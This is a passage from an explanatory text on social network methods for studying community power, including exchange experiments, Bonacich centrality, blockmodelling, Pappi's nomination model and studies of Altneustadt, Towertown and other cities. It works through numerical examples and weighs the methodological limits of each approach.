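Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi tested whether a central position gives power in bargaining. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016), in *Social Exchange Networks*, describe the design, which many later researchers adopted. Participants drew a position at random and kept it throughout. Two people with a tie could exchange offers on how to divide a fixed number of points until they agreed or ran out of time. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers restricted what participants knew so that a wish for equal shares would affect the results less.

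Each person could make only one deal per round. The four ties in the line were worth 24 points each. F1 and F2 could also deal with each other, but for only eight points. Bonacich left this tie out when he calculated his scores. Counting it like any other would have turned the line into a ring, in which all five positions are identical.

The team also simulated bargaining on a computer in the line and in three larger networks. D was at the centre of each, with a ring of Es around it and Fs at the edge. By Bonacich's account, the Es kept these average shares of each 24-point deal:

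| Network | E's share in deals with D | E's share in deals with F |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 actors, experiment | 13.97 | 15.43 |
| 5 actors, simulation | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 7 actors, simulation | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 10 actors, simulation | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 actors, simulation | 19.34 | 20.00 |

E got more than half in every case. In the experiment, D got about 10 points from a deal with E, and F got less than 9.

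The reason is that every 24-point deal needs an E. D and the two Fs compete for the two Es, so in every round at least one of them goes without a 24-point deal. Suppose D offers E1 an even split of 12 points each. F1's only alternative is to deal with F2, where an even split would bring four points, so F1 is better off offering E1 13 or 14. D can turn to E2 instead, but F2 has the same reason to outbid D there.

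The same reasoning suggests a limit to E's power. An F who can get four points elsewhere should refuse anything less from E, which leaves E with at most 20. E's average share from deals with F reached this limit in the 13-actor simulation, where several Fs depended on each E. The participants in the experiment stayed well below it.

These results are good evidence that a central position does not automatically bring power, but only the five-actor network involved real people. The results in the other rows depend on the rules the researchers gave their simulated bargainers. Getting a larger share of points is also different from having influence over a collective decision.

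Bonacich's measure with a negative β matches the results for the line fairly well. At −0.3 it puts E first and D ahead of F, which fits D's slightly better deals. But it fails on the seven-actor network, which has three arms instead of two. There the scores of D, E and F are in the ratio 3:2:1 whatever the value of β, so D always leads, although E got the better deals. Bonacich fixed this by letting the Fs count towards the Es' scores but not the reverse, a solution he admitted was ad hoc. Since he was fitting results he already knew, the match is weaker support for his measure than a successful prediction.

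Other researchers have since proposed many rival theories. Cook and Yamagishi argued that a person can't get more from a deal than the partner's best alternative allows, and that bargaining settles where the two people depend on each other equally. David Willer, Barry Markovsky and their colleagues put more weight on each person's risk of being left without a deal. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008 and found that a model from Willer's own group predicted best, while Cook and Yamagishi's came ninth. I would like someone outside both groups to repeat that comparison.

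It is hard to know how far these theories apply to a town. Neuhofer and colleagues found that most of them can be applied to networks of at most about 12 actors, far too few for Altneustadt. Differences in power also shrink as a network becomes denser. People in weak positions may combine, as Emerson expected. When Cook and Gillmore let the two weaker members of a three-person network form a coalition, the two often did, and the coalition then split the profits almost equally with the stronger member. Local leaders also do each other favours without agreeing on a return. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, a laboratory study, predicted that people would use their power less when exchanging such favours than in negotiated deals, and its results partly supported this.

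### Actors with the same ties

The three competitors in the line have no ties to each other, so a researcher looking for close-knit groups would never put them together. They are alike only in whom they deal with, a likeness called structural equivalence. Two actors are structurally equivalent if they have the same pattern of ties to everyone else, whether or not they are tied to each other.

By this strict definition, no two actors in the line are equivalent. F1 and F2 look like mirror images, but F1 deals with E1 and F2 with E2. If a third F joined the network, tied only to E1, it would be equivalent to F1, and E1 could replace either of them with the other.

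Exact equivalence is rare in real networks, so researchers look for actors whose ties are nearly the same. Mizruchi, in *Social Network Analysis*, describes the best-known method, blockmodelling, which Harrison White and his students developed in the 1970s. The researcher rearranges the table of ties so that similar actors are next to each other, which divides the table into rectangular blocks. The researcher then calculates the density of each block and replaces the block with a 1 if the density is above a chosen cutoff, or a 0 if it is below.

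Grouping the two Es together, and D with the two Fs, gives these densities:

| | E1, E2 | D, F1, F2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| E1, E2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| D, F1, F2 | 0.67 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the two blocks at 0.67 become 1s. The five actors reduce to a group of two and a group of three that deal only with each other. This small table explains the Es' success more directly than any of the centrality scores. The same reduction works for the seven-actor network, where three Es face four competitors.

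The result depends on the grouping and the cutoff, however. If the researcher puts D in a group of its own, the density between the Es and the Fs is 0.5, because only two of the four possible ties exist. With a cutoff of 0.6, that block becomes a 0 and the Fs seem to have no ties. White and his colleagues found that any cutoff from 0.10 to 0.50 gave similar results for a network of biomedical researchers. A researcher studying a town should also check whether the results hold across a range of cutoffs.

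When ties have a direction, a blockmodel can also reveal a hierarchy. Suppose members of one group name each other as friends but never name anyone in a second group, while members of the second group name people in both. Three of the four blocks are then 1s, and the single 0 shows that the first group has higher status.

Pappi used his existing sectors instead of searching for groups in the data. He split the odds that leaders in one sector would name those in another as influential into four parts: how common nominations are overall, how readily the first sector names people, how often people name the second sector, and whether the first sector names the second more or less than the other three parts would predict. A count of nominations received misses this last part, so he thought such a count could not describe a power structure by itself.

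A blockmodel and a smallest space picture can give different impressions. F1 and F2, for example, are at opposite ends of the line but in the same block. Mizruchi observes that the two methods often produce similar clusters in practice, so an analyst who finds they disagree has probably learned something about the network.

Some evidence suggests that equivalent actors behave alike. Mizruchi studied large American manufacturers and found that two firms were more likely to give money to the same political candidates if their directors sat on the boards of the same other firms. This indirect link mattered more than a direct link between the two firms' boards. He suggests that such firms hear the same things from the same sources. Ronald Burt argues that equivalent actors compete for the favour of the same third parties, and so copy each other. Either explanation could be true of two Altneustadt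 shopkeepers who deal with the same bank and councillors, and a researcher could not tell which from a map of their ties.

### Choosing a measure for information and for resources

A person who passes on news still has it. If F1 hears that the council wants to sell some land and tells E1, F1 can still tell others, and E1 can tell D. Contacts who hear a lot are therefore an advantage, so a positive β suits a map of information. Closeness is better for finding who hears first. Betweenness is better for finding who can keep news from others, provided the researcher checks that those others can't easily get it from someone else.

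A central position in a network can be a disadvantage. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied a price-fixing conspiracy among American makers of electrical equipment and found that the most central conspirators were the most likely to be found guilty. Mizruchi's explanation is that their position in the communications made them easier to detect.

Where one deal rules out another, as when a builder has one plot to sell, well-connected partners are a disadvantage because they can go elsewhere. This calls for a negative β, or for a count of how many people compete for how many partners. Whether one deal rules out another doesn't depend only on whether people are exchanging information or material goods. A bank with plenty of money can lend to two firms as easily as to one, so neither loan rules out the other. A mayor can't give the same hour to two separate meetings, even though only talk is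 exchanged in them. And a tip about a land sale is worth much less once every developer in town has heard it.

Researchers do not agree on what to call the bank's case. Bonacich calls a network "positive" when an exchange in one relation depends on an exchange in another, as when someone must hear news before passing it on. Neuhofer and colleagues use the same word for networks in which exchanges are independent. If the bank's loans are independent, neither a positive nor a negative β fits well. It would make more sense to set β near zero and ask how badly each borrower needs the money.

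A central position can also bring little power when it lies between powerful groups. Bonacich and William Roy studied American railroads between 1886 and 1905 and found that the most central companies in the network of shared directors were not especially powerful. Separate groups of allied companies held the power, and the central railroads were on the edge of all of them. A town councillor on good terms with two hostile factions might be in the same position.

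Bonacich and Rodan debated how to choose β in *Comment & Response on Choosing the 'β' Parameter*. Bonacich thought that the sign of β should depend on what the ties carry, and that a researcher could then estimate its size by comparing the scores with a separate measure of power. If the data favoured the wrong sign, he would conclude that the study rested on mistaken assumptions. A researcher who uses leaders' reputations to estimate β has to test the result on other data, because choosing β to fit those reputations inflates their agreement with the scores.

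Bonacich also recommended using the most negative β possible for bargaining networks, but the line is a counterexample. When β is below −0.5, D's score is lower than F's, even though D got better deals than F in the experiment.

Simon Rodan was concerned that in some networks the sign of β makes almost no difference to the scores. The seven-actor network is an extreme case, since its scores keep the same proportions for every β. If scores from such a network matched people's power, researchers could take the match as confirmation whether they had assumed that strong contacts help or that they hurt. It is therefore worth calculating the scores with both signs before comparing leaders' positions with their reputations, to see whether the comparison could distinguish between the two ideas.

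## Checking leaders' positions against their reputations

If a central position gives people influence, the leaders at the centre of Altneustadt's maps should also be the ones their colleagues named as influential. Laumann and Pappi had data on both position and reputation for the same small elite. They assigned each leader to an institutional sector, ranked the leaders by influence, and then examined the ties among them.

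### A dominant party and its rival

The informal ties followed party lines. Laumann and Pappi described a dominant clique around the Christian Democrats (CDU), West Germany's main centre-right party, and a rival clique around the Social Democrats (SPD).

In one step, they condensed the map by finding each set of people who can all reach one another by following the arrows, and replacing it with a single dot. In the earlier example of five people, only the mayor and the banker can reach each other, so they merge. Four dots remain, with arrows running from the editor and the union leader to the party chair, and from the party chair to the merged pair. A condensed map never contains a loop, because everyone in a loop merges into one dot. Researchers can therefore read it as a ranking of groups, at least where arrows connect them.

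Condensing can also exaggerate unity. If the banker named the editor, that one change would merge the banker, the editor, the party chair and the mayor. Laumann and Pappi went on to examine divisions inside each party's clique, and compared values and political strategies within and between the coalitions.

Ties among a clique's members can't establish on their own that the clique is dominant, because the leaders of a small opposition party may be just as close-knit as those of the majority. To tell which clique has more influence, the researcher needs other evidence, such as council seats, reputations or decisions.

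Such a split also makes the choice of centrality measure more important. Suppose that five Christian Democrats all know each other, three Social Democrats all know each other, and the only link between the parties is a newspaper editor with one contact in each. The editor has only two ties, fewer than any Christian Democrat, but lies on the shortest path between 15 pairs of other people. Only the editor's Christian Democratic contact has a higher betweenness, at 16. The editor may be very useful to both parties if they need each other's votes. But if the Christian Democrats have a secure majority, they have little reason to bargain with the Social Democrats, and the editor's betweenness would be a poor guide to influence.

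### Looking for leaders with the same ties

In the introduction to their book, Laumann and Pappi asked whether Altneustadt could be a fruit fly for their field, a small and convenient case for trying out methods. Pappi recalls that it did serve that purpose for two doctoral students, Ronald Burt in Chicago and Ronald Breiger under Harrison White at Harvard, who both used the Altneustadt data to test their own approaches.

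Laumann and Pappi had worked from path distances, whereas Burt and Breiger grouped leaders by structural equivalence. Suppose a party leader has ties to four followers, who have no ties to each other or to anyone else. A map of distances shows the five as a coalition clustered around the leader. Grouping by structural equivalence puts the four followers together, as interchangeable, and the leader in a separate position.

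The second grouping allows a sharper test against reputation. If position determines influence, people in the same position should have about the same reputation. If one of the four followers turned out to be much more influential than the rest, the cause would have to be something the map doesn't show, perhaps money or a public office.

In *Positions in Multiple Network Systems, Part Two*, Burt (1977) asked which patterns of relations defined the different statuses within the elite, which kinds of relation separated one status from another, and how leaders' resources were related to their prestige. A researcher who leaves out resources may attribute their effect to the network. For example, a bank director may be both well connected and highly regarded because he controls loans.

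Agreement between the two methods would be weak confirmation, because all these researchers relied on the same interviews. If the leaders had concealed some contacts, Burt and Breiger would have missed them too.

### Pappi's formula for who names whom

Pappi took the average number of nominations that a sector's members received as the traditional measure of its power. His fuller description, which splits the odds of a nomination into four parts, has this form:

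log(named / not named) = θ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ

"Named" is the number of times members of sector i called members of sector j influential, and "not named" is the number of times they could have done so but didn't. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of a nomination. Using logarithms lets the researcher add the effects of the separate factors that influence these odds instead of multiplying them.

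- θ (theta) reflects how common nominations are overall, and so estimates the density of the network.
- αᵢ (alpha) is higher when sector i names many people. Pappi calls this expansiveness.
- βⱼ (beta) is higher when other leaders often name people in sector j. It is the part that corresponds to the traditional measure of power, and has nothing to do with the β in Bonacich's formula.
- γᵢⱼ (gamma) is what remains. It is positive when i names j more readily than the other terms would predict, and negative when it does so less readily.

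Suppose that a town has three sectors, with these odds of nomination:

| Sector doing the naming | Christian Democrats named | Social Democrats named | Business named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Christian Democrats | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Social Democrats | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Business | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Odds of 2 mean that Christian Democrats named each other twice for every time they did not. To separate the terms, the researcher needs a convention. A common one is that the α's average zero, the β's average zero, and the γ's average zero in every row and column. Under this convention, θ in this table is −0.69, the natural logarithm of 0.5. All three α's are zero because the sectors are equally ready to name people. β is +0.69 for the Christian Democrats, zero for the Social Democrats and −0.69 for business.

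These terms alone would predict odds of 1 for nominations among Christian Democrats, but the actual odds are 2, so γ is +0.69. It is also +0.69 among Social Democrats, and −0.69 between the two parties in either direction. Every γ for business is zero. Business leaders name Christian Democrats more often than Social Democrats, but only as much as the Christian Democrats' general standing would predict.

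Pappi wanted to distinguish two ideas of local power. In the institutional one, the main gap is between the council and administration at the core of the elite and the sectors around them, so one would expect high β's for the central sectors and γ's near zero. In the political one, the main gap is between coalitions, so one would expect positive γ's within coalitions and negative ones between them. On this second view, the researcher also asks how large the stronger coalition's lead is and how power is distributed inside it. The invented town above shows some of both patterns. If its business leaders had been allied with the Christian Democrats, the γ between those two sectors would probably have been positive too.

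A simple average would hide much of this, and it also depends on the size of each sector. If each of the three sectors had ten members and everyone answered, a Christian Democrat would receive about 14.3 nominations on average and a Social Democrat about 9.8. With twenty Christian Democrats and the same odds of being named, the averages would rise to 21.0 and 11.8. The Christian Democrats would gain more, mainly because each would have ten more party colleagues who could name them. The researcher shouldn't infer from the higher average that a large party group is more influential than a small one, though it may well be.

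In what Pappi calls the simplest case, all the γ's are zero and each sector's α equals its β. The odds that i names j then equal the odds that j names i, and a sector's power depends only on how much it takes part in the system. The example is far from this case, since business names Christian Democrats at odds of 1, but Christian Democrats name business at odds of only 0.25. We would expect this asymmetry if reputation reflected power and not just acquaintance. Two people who know each other may each name the other, but a shopkeeper can consider the mayor influential without the mayor thinking the same of the shopkeeper.

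With three sectors, though, the full formula has nine free numbers once the conventions are in place, and there are only nine odds to fit. It can reproduce any table exactly, so it can't be tested unless the researcher leaves out some terms. Without the γ's, five numbers have to fit nine odds, and a poor fit shows that general standing isn't enough to explain who names whom. In a small elite, one sector may never name another. The odds are then zero, which has no logarithm, so the researcher has to merge sectors or drop some terms.

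### When the same people supply both answers

Altneustadt's leaders reported both the ties and the reputations, so the same people's errors could make the two match.

The bias can be large even when few people exaggerate. Suppose two leaders each have ten real contacts in the elite. Among the leaders who have no contact with them, 30 call the first one influential and five call the second one influential. If one in five of those people also claims a contact that doesn't exist, and the researcher counts a tie whenever either person reports it, the first leader ends up with 16 ties and the second with 11. The leader with the better reputation then looks more central, even though both have the same number of real contacts.

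A researcher could reduce this problem by dividing the respondents at random, drawing the map from one half's answers and counting reputations from the other half's. A leader's wish to claim a powerful friend would then affect only one of the two measures. The map would be rougher, since with 46 leaders each half has only 23. Splitting the answers also wouldn't correct for beliefs that the whole elite shares. If everyone has read in the newspaper that the mayor runs the town, both halves may overstate their contact with the mayor and call the mayor influential. Records of meetings or appointments would be a better check on the ties.

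Small numbers are a problem even when the answers are honest. If 46 leaders were independent cases drawn from a larger group, a correlation of 0.5 between position and reputation would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.69. The cases are not independent, however, because each leader's answers help determine everyone else's scores. Treating pairs of leaders as the cases raises the number to 1,035 but does not solve this problem, because each leader appears in 45 pairs and one unusually talkative respondent can affect all of them.

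### Whether influence attracts ties

Even if position and reputation matched closely, and the measurements were sound, the ties might be a result of influence rather than its cause. A new mayor may have had few contacts outside her party before the election, but people telephone her once she is mayor. A year later, she would appear in a survey near the centre of the map, with a high reputation.

König and Bräuninger (1998) treat the network as the thing to explain. One of their hypotheses is that differences between actors usually affect whether they form exchange ties with the core decision-makers on a policy, but that the effect is weaker when the proposal comes from the government. This would make sense in a town too. A developer who dislikes the majority party's building plan still has to talk to the people who can pass it, but he can ignore an opposition plan that has no chance of passing.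 If so, some of the majority's central position in the network comes from its votes.

In *A causal modelling approach to the study of a community elite's influence structure*, Laumann, Verbrugge and Pappi (1974) tried to model the causes of the influence structure as well as describe it. In causal modelling, the researcher decides which variables could affect which others, then estimates how strong each effect is. The estimates are only as good as that decision, which data from a single survey often can't correct.

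An example with three variables shows why. Suppose that holding public office has a correlation of 0.6 with having many ties and also 0.6 with reputation, and that ties and reputation have a correlation of 0.5. One researcher assumes that office affects ties, and that both affect reputation. The estimated effect of ties on reputation, holding office constant, is

(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.22.

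Another researcher assumes that office affects reputation, and that people then seek out those with a good reputation. The same calculation gives an estimated effect of reputation on ties that is also 0.22. Both models reproduce all three correlations perfectly. If office had been more closely related to reputation than to ties, or the reverse, the two estimates would have differed, but both models would still have fit perfectly.

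In the example, controlling for office removes more than half of the original correlation of 0.5, because office-holders tend to have both more ties and better reputations. Office matters particularly in Altneustadt, because West German towns concentrated nearly all formal local authority in their elected councils. Towertown divided authority among the city, the county, the school district and various special-purpose districts. Laumann had looked for an American town that resembled Altneustadt in other ways, so comparing the two sets of leaders holds some things roughly constant. If position and reputation were related equally strongly in both towns, it would be harder to attribute the relation to council seats. A difference would be harder to interpret, because two towns in different countries differ in many other ways.

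Repeated surveys would do more to establish the order of events. Pappi returned to Altneustadt after 1978 and studied how its elite had changed, working with Peter Kappelhoff and Christian Melbeck. With two surveys, a researcher can compare leaders who started with similar reputations and check whether the better-connected ones had gained more reputation by the second survey. The researcher can also check whether leaders who started with better reputations gained more ties. But in the several years between surveys, a leader can win an office, make new contacts and become well known in any order. Interviews shortly before and after an election would be more informative, because the researcher would know when the office changed hands.

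Reputation can also create the influence it is supposed to measure. Suppose councillors drop a plan for a bypass because they expect the banker to fight it, and the banker never says a word. If they would otherwise have gone ahead, he has influenced the decision, even if he didn't mind the bypass. The reputational question could identify him. It would also identify people whom everyone calls powerful but nobody obeys, and the answers alone don't show which kind a leader is.

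Pappi asked whether a leader's influence on a particular matter matches his lasting position of power and, if it doesn't, which will prevail in the long run.

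## Checking organizations' positions against their influence

A town's main bank, hospital and political parties usually outlast the people who lead them. If leaders' influence comes mostly from their organizations, researchers should map organizations instead of individuals. Domhoff traces this approach to Hunter and Mills, who both treated organizations, rather than social classes or voluntary groups, as the key to power.

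Bishop (1974), in *Interorganizational Dimensions of Participation and Power in Community Planning*, argued that a town's decisions affect people mainly through the organizations they work for or belong to. A resident can ignore a rezoning plan, but a firm whose land it covers will send someone to the hearings. That person may only be carrying out the directors' policy. The people who take part in decisions would then differ from the people with reputations for influence, even if both came from the same organizations.

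Linton Freeman, who later defined the three measures of centrality, found some evidence for this in 1963. By Bishop's account, he and his colleagues identified a community's 32 top leaders by reputation and again by their part in decisions, and the two methods agreed only 33% of the time. When they credited the head of each organization with the participation of all its members, agreement rose to 65%. Under this count, a bank president who took no part himself would get credit if three of his officers sat on redevelopment committees.

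The new count also favours the heads of large organizations, since a bank with 200 employees can send more people to meetings than a law firm with four. If interviewees also tend to name those heads, the count would match their answers more closely even if the heads never told their staff what to do.

Bishop's own survey fits the theory only in part. He surveyed 111 volunteer members of a community planning agency and had members of each committee rate the value of one another's contributions. Attendance was most closely related to how much influence an organization had on its representative. But an organization's power had little relationship with its representative's power inside the agency. Organizations could apparently get their representatives to attend without being able to make other members listen to them. The agency couldn't make binding decisions, so powerful organizations had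 little reason to apply pressure there, though they might have behaved differently before a council vote.

### People with posts in several organizations

Robert Perrucci and Marc Pilisuk (1970) looked for influence in the links between organizations. As Bishop describes their study of a Midwestern town, they listed everyone who held an executive or policy-making post in any organization, and found 26 people who held such posts in three or more. These 26 made up 2% of the list, which implies roughly 1,300 names. Perrucci and Pilisuk compared them with a matched set of people from the rest of the list, and the 26 were more powerful on all the study's measures.

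A few people will hold several posts even in a town without an elite. Suppose 400 organizations have four posts each and fill all 1,600 at random from 5,000 willing adults. About 1,370 people would hold at least one post, and about 21 of them, or 1.6%, would hold three or more. Finding 26 such people is by itself weak evidence of an elite.

The leaders' reputations are better evidence, but someone with three posts meets more people than someone with one, and interviewees may just name people they have met. Perrucci and Pilisuk could check this because 11 of the 26 leaders formed a closed network through the boards they shared. These 11 had stronger reputations for power than the other leaders with the same number of posts, and were more alike socially.

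A network like this is unlikely to arise by chance. If posts in the invented town were filled at random, two people with posts in three organizations each would share an organization only about 2% of the time. A group of 26 such people would contain about seven linked pairs, and joining 11 people together takes at least ten links. A few very large boards would make such a network more likely, but probably not by enough to make chance a likely explanation.

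It is harder to tell whether the shared boards gave the 11 their reputations, because boards tend to recruit people who are already well regarded, and people from the same social circle may recommend each other. Bishop took the study to suggest that the 11 could command far more resources than any similar number of people, and would use them on the same side of any issue. This claim goes well beyond a comparison of reputations. A director usually has one vote among several on each board, and a hospital's board can't spend its budget on a campaign for a bypass. To support the claim, a researcher would have to find issues on which these organizations had committed money or staff.

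In *Persistence and Change in Interorganizational Elite Networks*, Lewis, at Purdue University, repeated a twelve-year-old study of a small Midwestern community. The original was almost certainly Perrucci and Pilisuk's, because Lewis looked for the same two groups. One was leaders with posts in several organizations, and the other was a smaller, closely connected group among them. The number of organizations and leaders had more than doubled, but both groups were still there, though the smaller one had different members. Those members were close to each other in business, social life and values.

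This supports the idea that the pattern doesn't depend on particular people. One would again expect some leaders to hold several posts by chance, so the close inner group is the more important finding. But the organizations had changed somewhat too, and private business had become much more prominent among them. The pattern had outlasted some of the organizations as well as the people, so one can't conclude that the same organizations ran the town throughout.

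Lewis also found that personal resources mattered for becoming a leader, as well as the resources that came with a position. Economic resources were important for general influence but didn't help people move to higher levels of leadership. The resources associated with influence on a specific issue differed from those associated with general influence. A researcher who reduces every leader to a set of board seats would miss these differences.

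### Comparing position with budget in Towertown

Shared leaders are only one kind of tie between organizations. In *Exchange networks and community politics*, Galaskiewicz (1979) used the Towertown records of money, information and support to study influence in the town. He compared an organization's position in these three networks with its budget, staff and purpose as possible predictors of its reputation for influence, how active it was on local issues, and how often it succeeded.

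A central position means something different in each network, partly because some kinds of tie are much more common than others. The totals Galaskiewicz and Marsden analysed imply that the average organization sent information to about 18 of the other 72, support to 11 and money to seven.

The comparison has to include an organization's purpose because its work alone can make it central. The radio station, for example, is central on the map of information, as expected of a business that collects and broadcasts news, but the council may still ignore what the station wants. A researcher who left purpose out could mistake the station's many ties for evidence of influence.

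In the money network, the direction of the ties matters most. *Positions, Roles, and Dependencies in a Community Interorganization System* (1984) applied structural equivalence to the same three resources in two communities. For money, it distinguished organizations that generate, consume and transmit the resource, and analysed how far organizations depended on each role. It then examined how organizations' perceived influence in community affairs varied with their position in the network.

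Suppose three firms give money to a charitable fund, which pays for four local agencies. The fund is a transmitter with seven ties, while each firm and each agency has one. All 12 paths from a firm to an agency run through the fund, so it is the most central organization by all the usual measures. But its influence depends on the terms of the gifts. The agencies have good reason to please the fund if the firms let it spend as it likes. If one firm supplies 90% of the money and could easily give it to someone else, the fund has good reason to please that firm.

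A map that records only whether money passes can't distinguish between these cases. All three firms have the same single tie, so they are structurally equivalent, although one is far more important to the fund than the other two. To measure dependence, the researcher would need to know how much each firm gives and, roughly, where else the fund could get money.

Comparing the effects of position and budget raises a statistical problem, because organizations with large budgets tend to have many ties. Suppose that position has a correlation of 0.6 with reputation, budget has a correlation of 0.5 with reputation, and position and budget have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Holding each predictor constant in turn, as in the earlier example of ties and public office, gives:

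effect of position = (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.47

effect of budget = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.22

Position appears to matter about twice as much as budget, but perhaps only because the researcher measured it better. If only 70% of the variation in the recorded budgets reflects real differences, correcting for the error changes the two effects to 0.35 and 0.34.

Budgets in a town like Towertown would be hard to measure well. A branch factory can report its own spending or its parent company's, and a state university spends most of its money on teaching, which has little to do with local politics. Even without such errors, the gap of 0.25 between 0.47 and 0.22 would not be conclusive, because with 73 organizations its standard error would be about 0.21.

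Reputation, activity and success also need separate tests. A political party takes part in most local disputes because that is its purpose, so its activity is weak evidence of its position. Success means ending up on the winning side, which an organization can do by waiting to see who is ahead. If a central position predicted reputation but not success, the most likely explanation would be that central organizations are well known.

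Research on individuals gives some reason to expect that an organization's position affects its influence. In a 2004 review, *Taking Stock of Networks and Organizations*, Brass, Galaskiewicz and colleagues found that people in central positions tended to have more power, both in laboratory groups and inside organizations. Whom they were tied to also mattered. In one organization, closeness to a dominant group of four men was strongly related to power and promotion. But the effect might be weaker among a town's organizations because a bank, a church and a trade union, unlike colleagues in a firm, have no shared employer who can reward them for cooperating.

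### Branches, internal divisions and size

Researchers who treat an organization as a single actor assume that it can make its own decisions, but a branch often can't. Suppose that a factory employs 900 people in a town but its head office is elsewhere. The plant manager may have few local ties and no authority to promise anything, so the factory will be at the edge of the map. The council may still design its road plan around the factory because it fears that head office will close it. The town depends on the parent company, which isn't on the map.

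Lewis found that outside corporations had less influence in the Purdue study's town than other research had suggested, but the leaders who were gaining influence showed signs that outside control might predominate ten years later. In Towertown, organizations with outside owners were unlikely to send money to others, so a researcher who relied on the money network could easily underestimate their influence.

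An organization can also be divided. A university's president may support a new shopping district while its planning professors campaign against it. If the survey has one informant for the university, the map will show only the contacts that person knows about and considers official. Brass and colleagues add that people who link their group to others may have influence outside it but be peripheral, even expendable, within it. The university's representative on a town committee could be such a person, in which case other committee members would overestimate what the representative can get the university to do.

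It isn't always clear whether a tie belongs to the organization or to the people who maintain it. One study reviewed by Brass and colleagues found that companies were less likely to change auditors when the individuals who worked together had become attached to each other. Another found that the departure of top executives rarely led advertisers to drop their agencies. If ties in a town depend mostly on individuals, a map of organizations could be out of date as soon as a few people change jobs. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey after a bank or a charity has replaced its director.

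Size creates a different difficulty. Suppose that each employee of an organization has a 2% chance of regular contact with any other given organization, independently of colleagues, and that one such contact counts as a tie. With 72 other organizations on the map, staff numbers alone make a large difference:

| Number of staff | Chance of a tie to a given organization | Expected number of ties |
|---:|---:|---:|
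| 5 | 10% | 7 |
| 20 | 33% | 24 |
| 100 | 87% | 62 |

The large organization's ties are real, but its leaders may know nothing about most of them. It may also be influential for reasons unrelated to its ties, such as the number of jobs it provides. Controlling for staff helps separate these explanations if researchers account for ties increasing more slowly as staff grows. In the table, the first 15 extra employees add 17 ties, and the next 80 add 38. If researchers assume that each employee adds the same number of ties, they could mistake some of the effect of size for an effect of position.

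Inequality among organizations also affects who their partners are. Labadie's *Inequality and Heterogeneity in Interorganizational Networks* compared networks of organizations in twelve Midwestern cities, using measures such as staff, budget and prestige. In cities where organizations were more unequal, partners were further apart in status. Brass and colleagues give evidence that investment banks and other firms often prefer partners of similar status, but where there is one giant employer and dozens of small charities, most possible partners are far apart, whatever the organizations prefer. A large organization in such a city could become central merely because so many small ones need something from it. By Emerson's reasoning, their need would give it power over them, but not necessarily over a council that needs nothing from it.

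### Later studies in Chicago, Glasgow and Bristol

More recent researchers have asked both what a whole network of local organizations can accomplish and which of its members are prominent. Greenberg, De La Rosa Aceves and colleagues (2017), in *Network Effectiveness in Neighborhood Collaborations*, studied nine Chicago neighborhoods for MDRC, an American organization that evaluates social programmes. They surveyed community organizations in 2013 and interviewed both central and peripheral ones. They mapped different kinds of work separately, including education, housing and public policy.

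Housing and education projects seemed to go better where the best-connected organizations were also closely tied to each other, since each brought its own resources and contacts. Efforts to influence public policy seemed to benefit more from a broker, an organization that connects others that would otherwise have no link. Most of these brokers were community organizing groups, and they were often the only connection between small local organizations and elected officials.

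Greenberg and colleagues found that the brokers worked to bring the small organizations into campaigns. Brokers with the same high betweenness could have kept those organizations away from the officials, and the researchers could tell which was happening only because they had done interviews. An organizing group needs many supporters, so it has a reason to include others, which a property developer in the same position might not have.

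*MDRC's Power in Community Networks*, a web feature from the same project, compares how concentrated the networks were. In public policy and organizing, a few organizations held most of the network power in Austin, while it was spread more evenly in Little Village. But MDRC used centrality to measure power, so the comparison can't show whether the central organizations in Austin got their way more often. To show that, the researchers would have needed a separate measure, such as reputation or the results of disputes.

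The findings about projects relate the networks to a separate outcome, but they cover only nine neighborhoods. A neighborhood with experienced, well-funded organizations might have both a closely tied core and successful projects, even if neither caused the other. Greenberg and colleagues planned to use a second survey, from 2016, to see how the networks had changed. That comparison could at least show whether close ties came before successful projects.

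Baldassarri and Diani (2007), in *The Integrative Power of Civic Networks*, studied voluntary associations in Glasgow and Bristol. They distinguished "transactions", in which associations exchange information and resources, from "social bonds", in which they also share core members. In both cities, social bonds held together dense clusters of associations with similar interests, and transactions linked the clusters. The networks had several centres rather than a single hierarchy.

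This suggests that mapping organizations only through the people they share, as Perrucci and Pilisuk did, would have shown the clusters in Glasgow or Bristol but missed many of the links between them. An association that connected two clusters through joint campaigns could have seemed isolated from one of them.

Baldassarri and Diani argue that a network with several centres is hard to break up because it doesn't depend on any single member. A hierarchy can mobilize more people quickly, but may collapse if its central organization leaves. These claims concern collective action among associations, and the study covered only groups that were independent of the state and acted for public or collective interests. It left out council departments and large private employers, even if every cluster depended on one. So the associations could have had no dominant member in a city where one employer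 usually got its way.

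## Checking whether the map predicts decisions

Decisions are a harder test of a map of ties than reputations are, because reputations are opinions, and in Altneustadt they came from the same people who reported the ties. If the map shows who has influence, a researcher should be able to use it to predict, before a vote, who will get their way.

Pappi wanted to rule out the possibility that one group makes up the elite while another makes the decisions. He asked where people's interests in a particular solution come from, how they trade influence before the decision, and how the lasting power structure affects the result. He expected a leader's sector to determine what the leader wanted, except in bodies such as the council, which take up the interests of people outside them.

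Researchers have mostly tested their predictions on decisions whose results they already knew. This can still be a fair test if they fix the forecasting rule first, and if the results didn't affect what people told them about ties and interests. The second condition is hard to meet in interviews, because after a vote people may remember being on better terms with the winners than they were.

### Recording who took which side

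For Altneustadt, the sides come from interviews in which leaders gave their own and each other's positions on four topics. Informal ties followed party lines, so the map predicts that when leaders disagree, they will divide into Christian Democratic and Social Democratic camps, and the camp around the dominant party will win. An issue that split the Christian Democrats evenly would be evidence against the map.

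Leaders' reports about each other can fill gaps, but a leader who doesn't know a colleague's view may guess it from the colleague's party, which would make the camps look more united than they were. It is safer to assign leaders to sides based on their own answers, and to use their reports about others to judge how well informed they are.

Four topics are also very few, since someone who tossed a coin for each would forecast all four correctly one time in 16. And if one party holds a majority on the council, anyone can forecast, without interviewing any leaders, that it will win. The map adds something only where a forecast based on council seats would be wrong or impossible, as in a dispute within the majority party.

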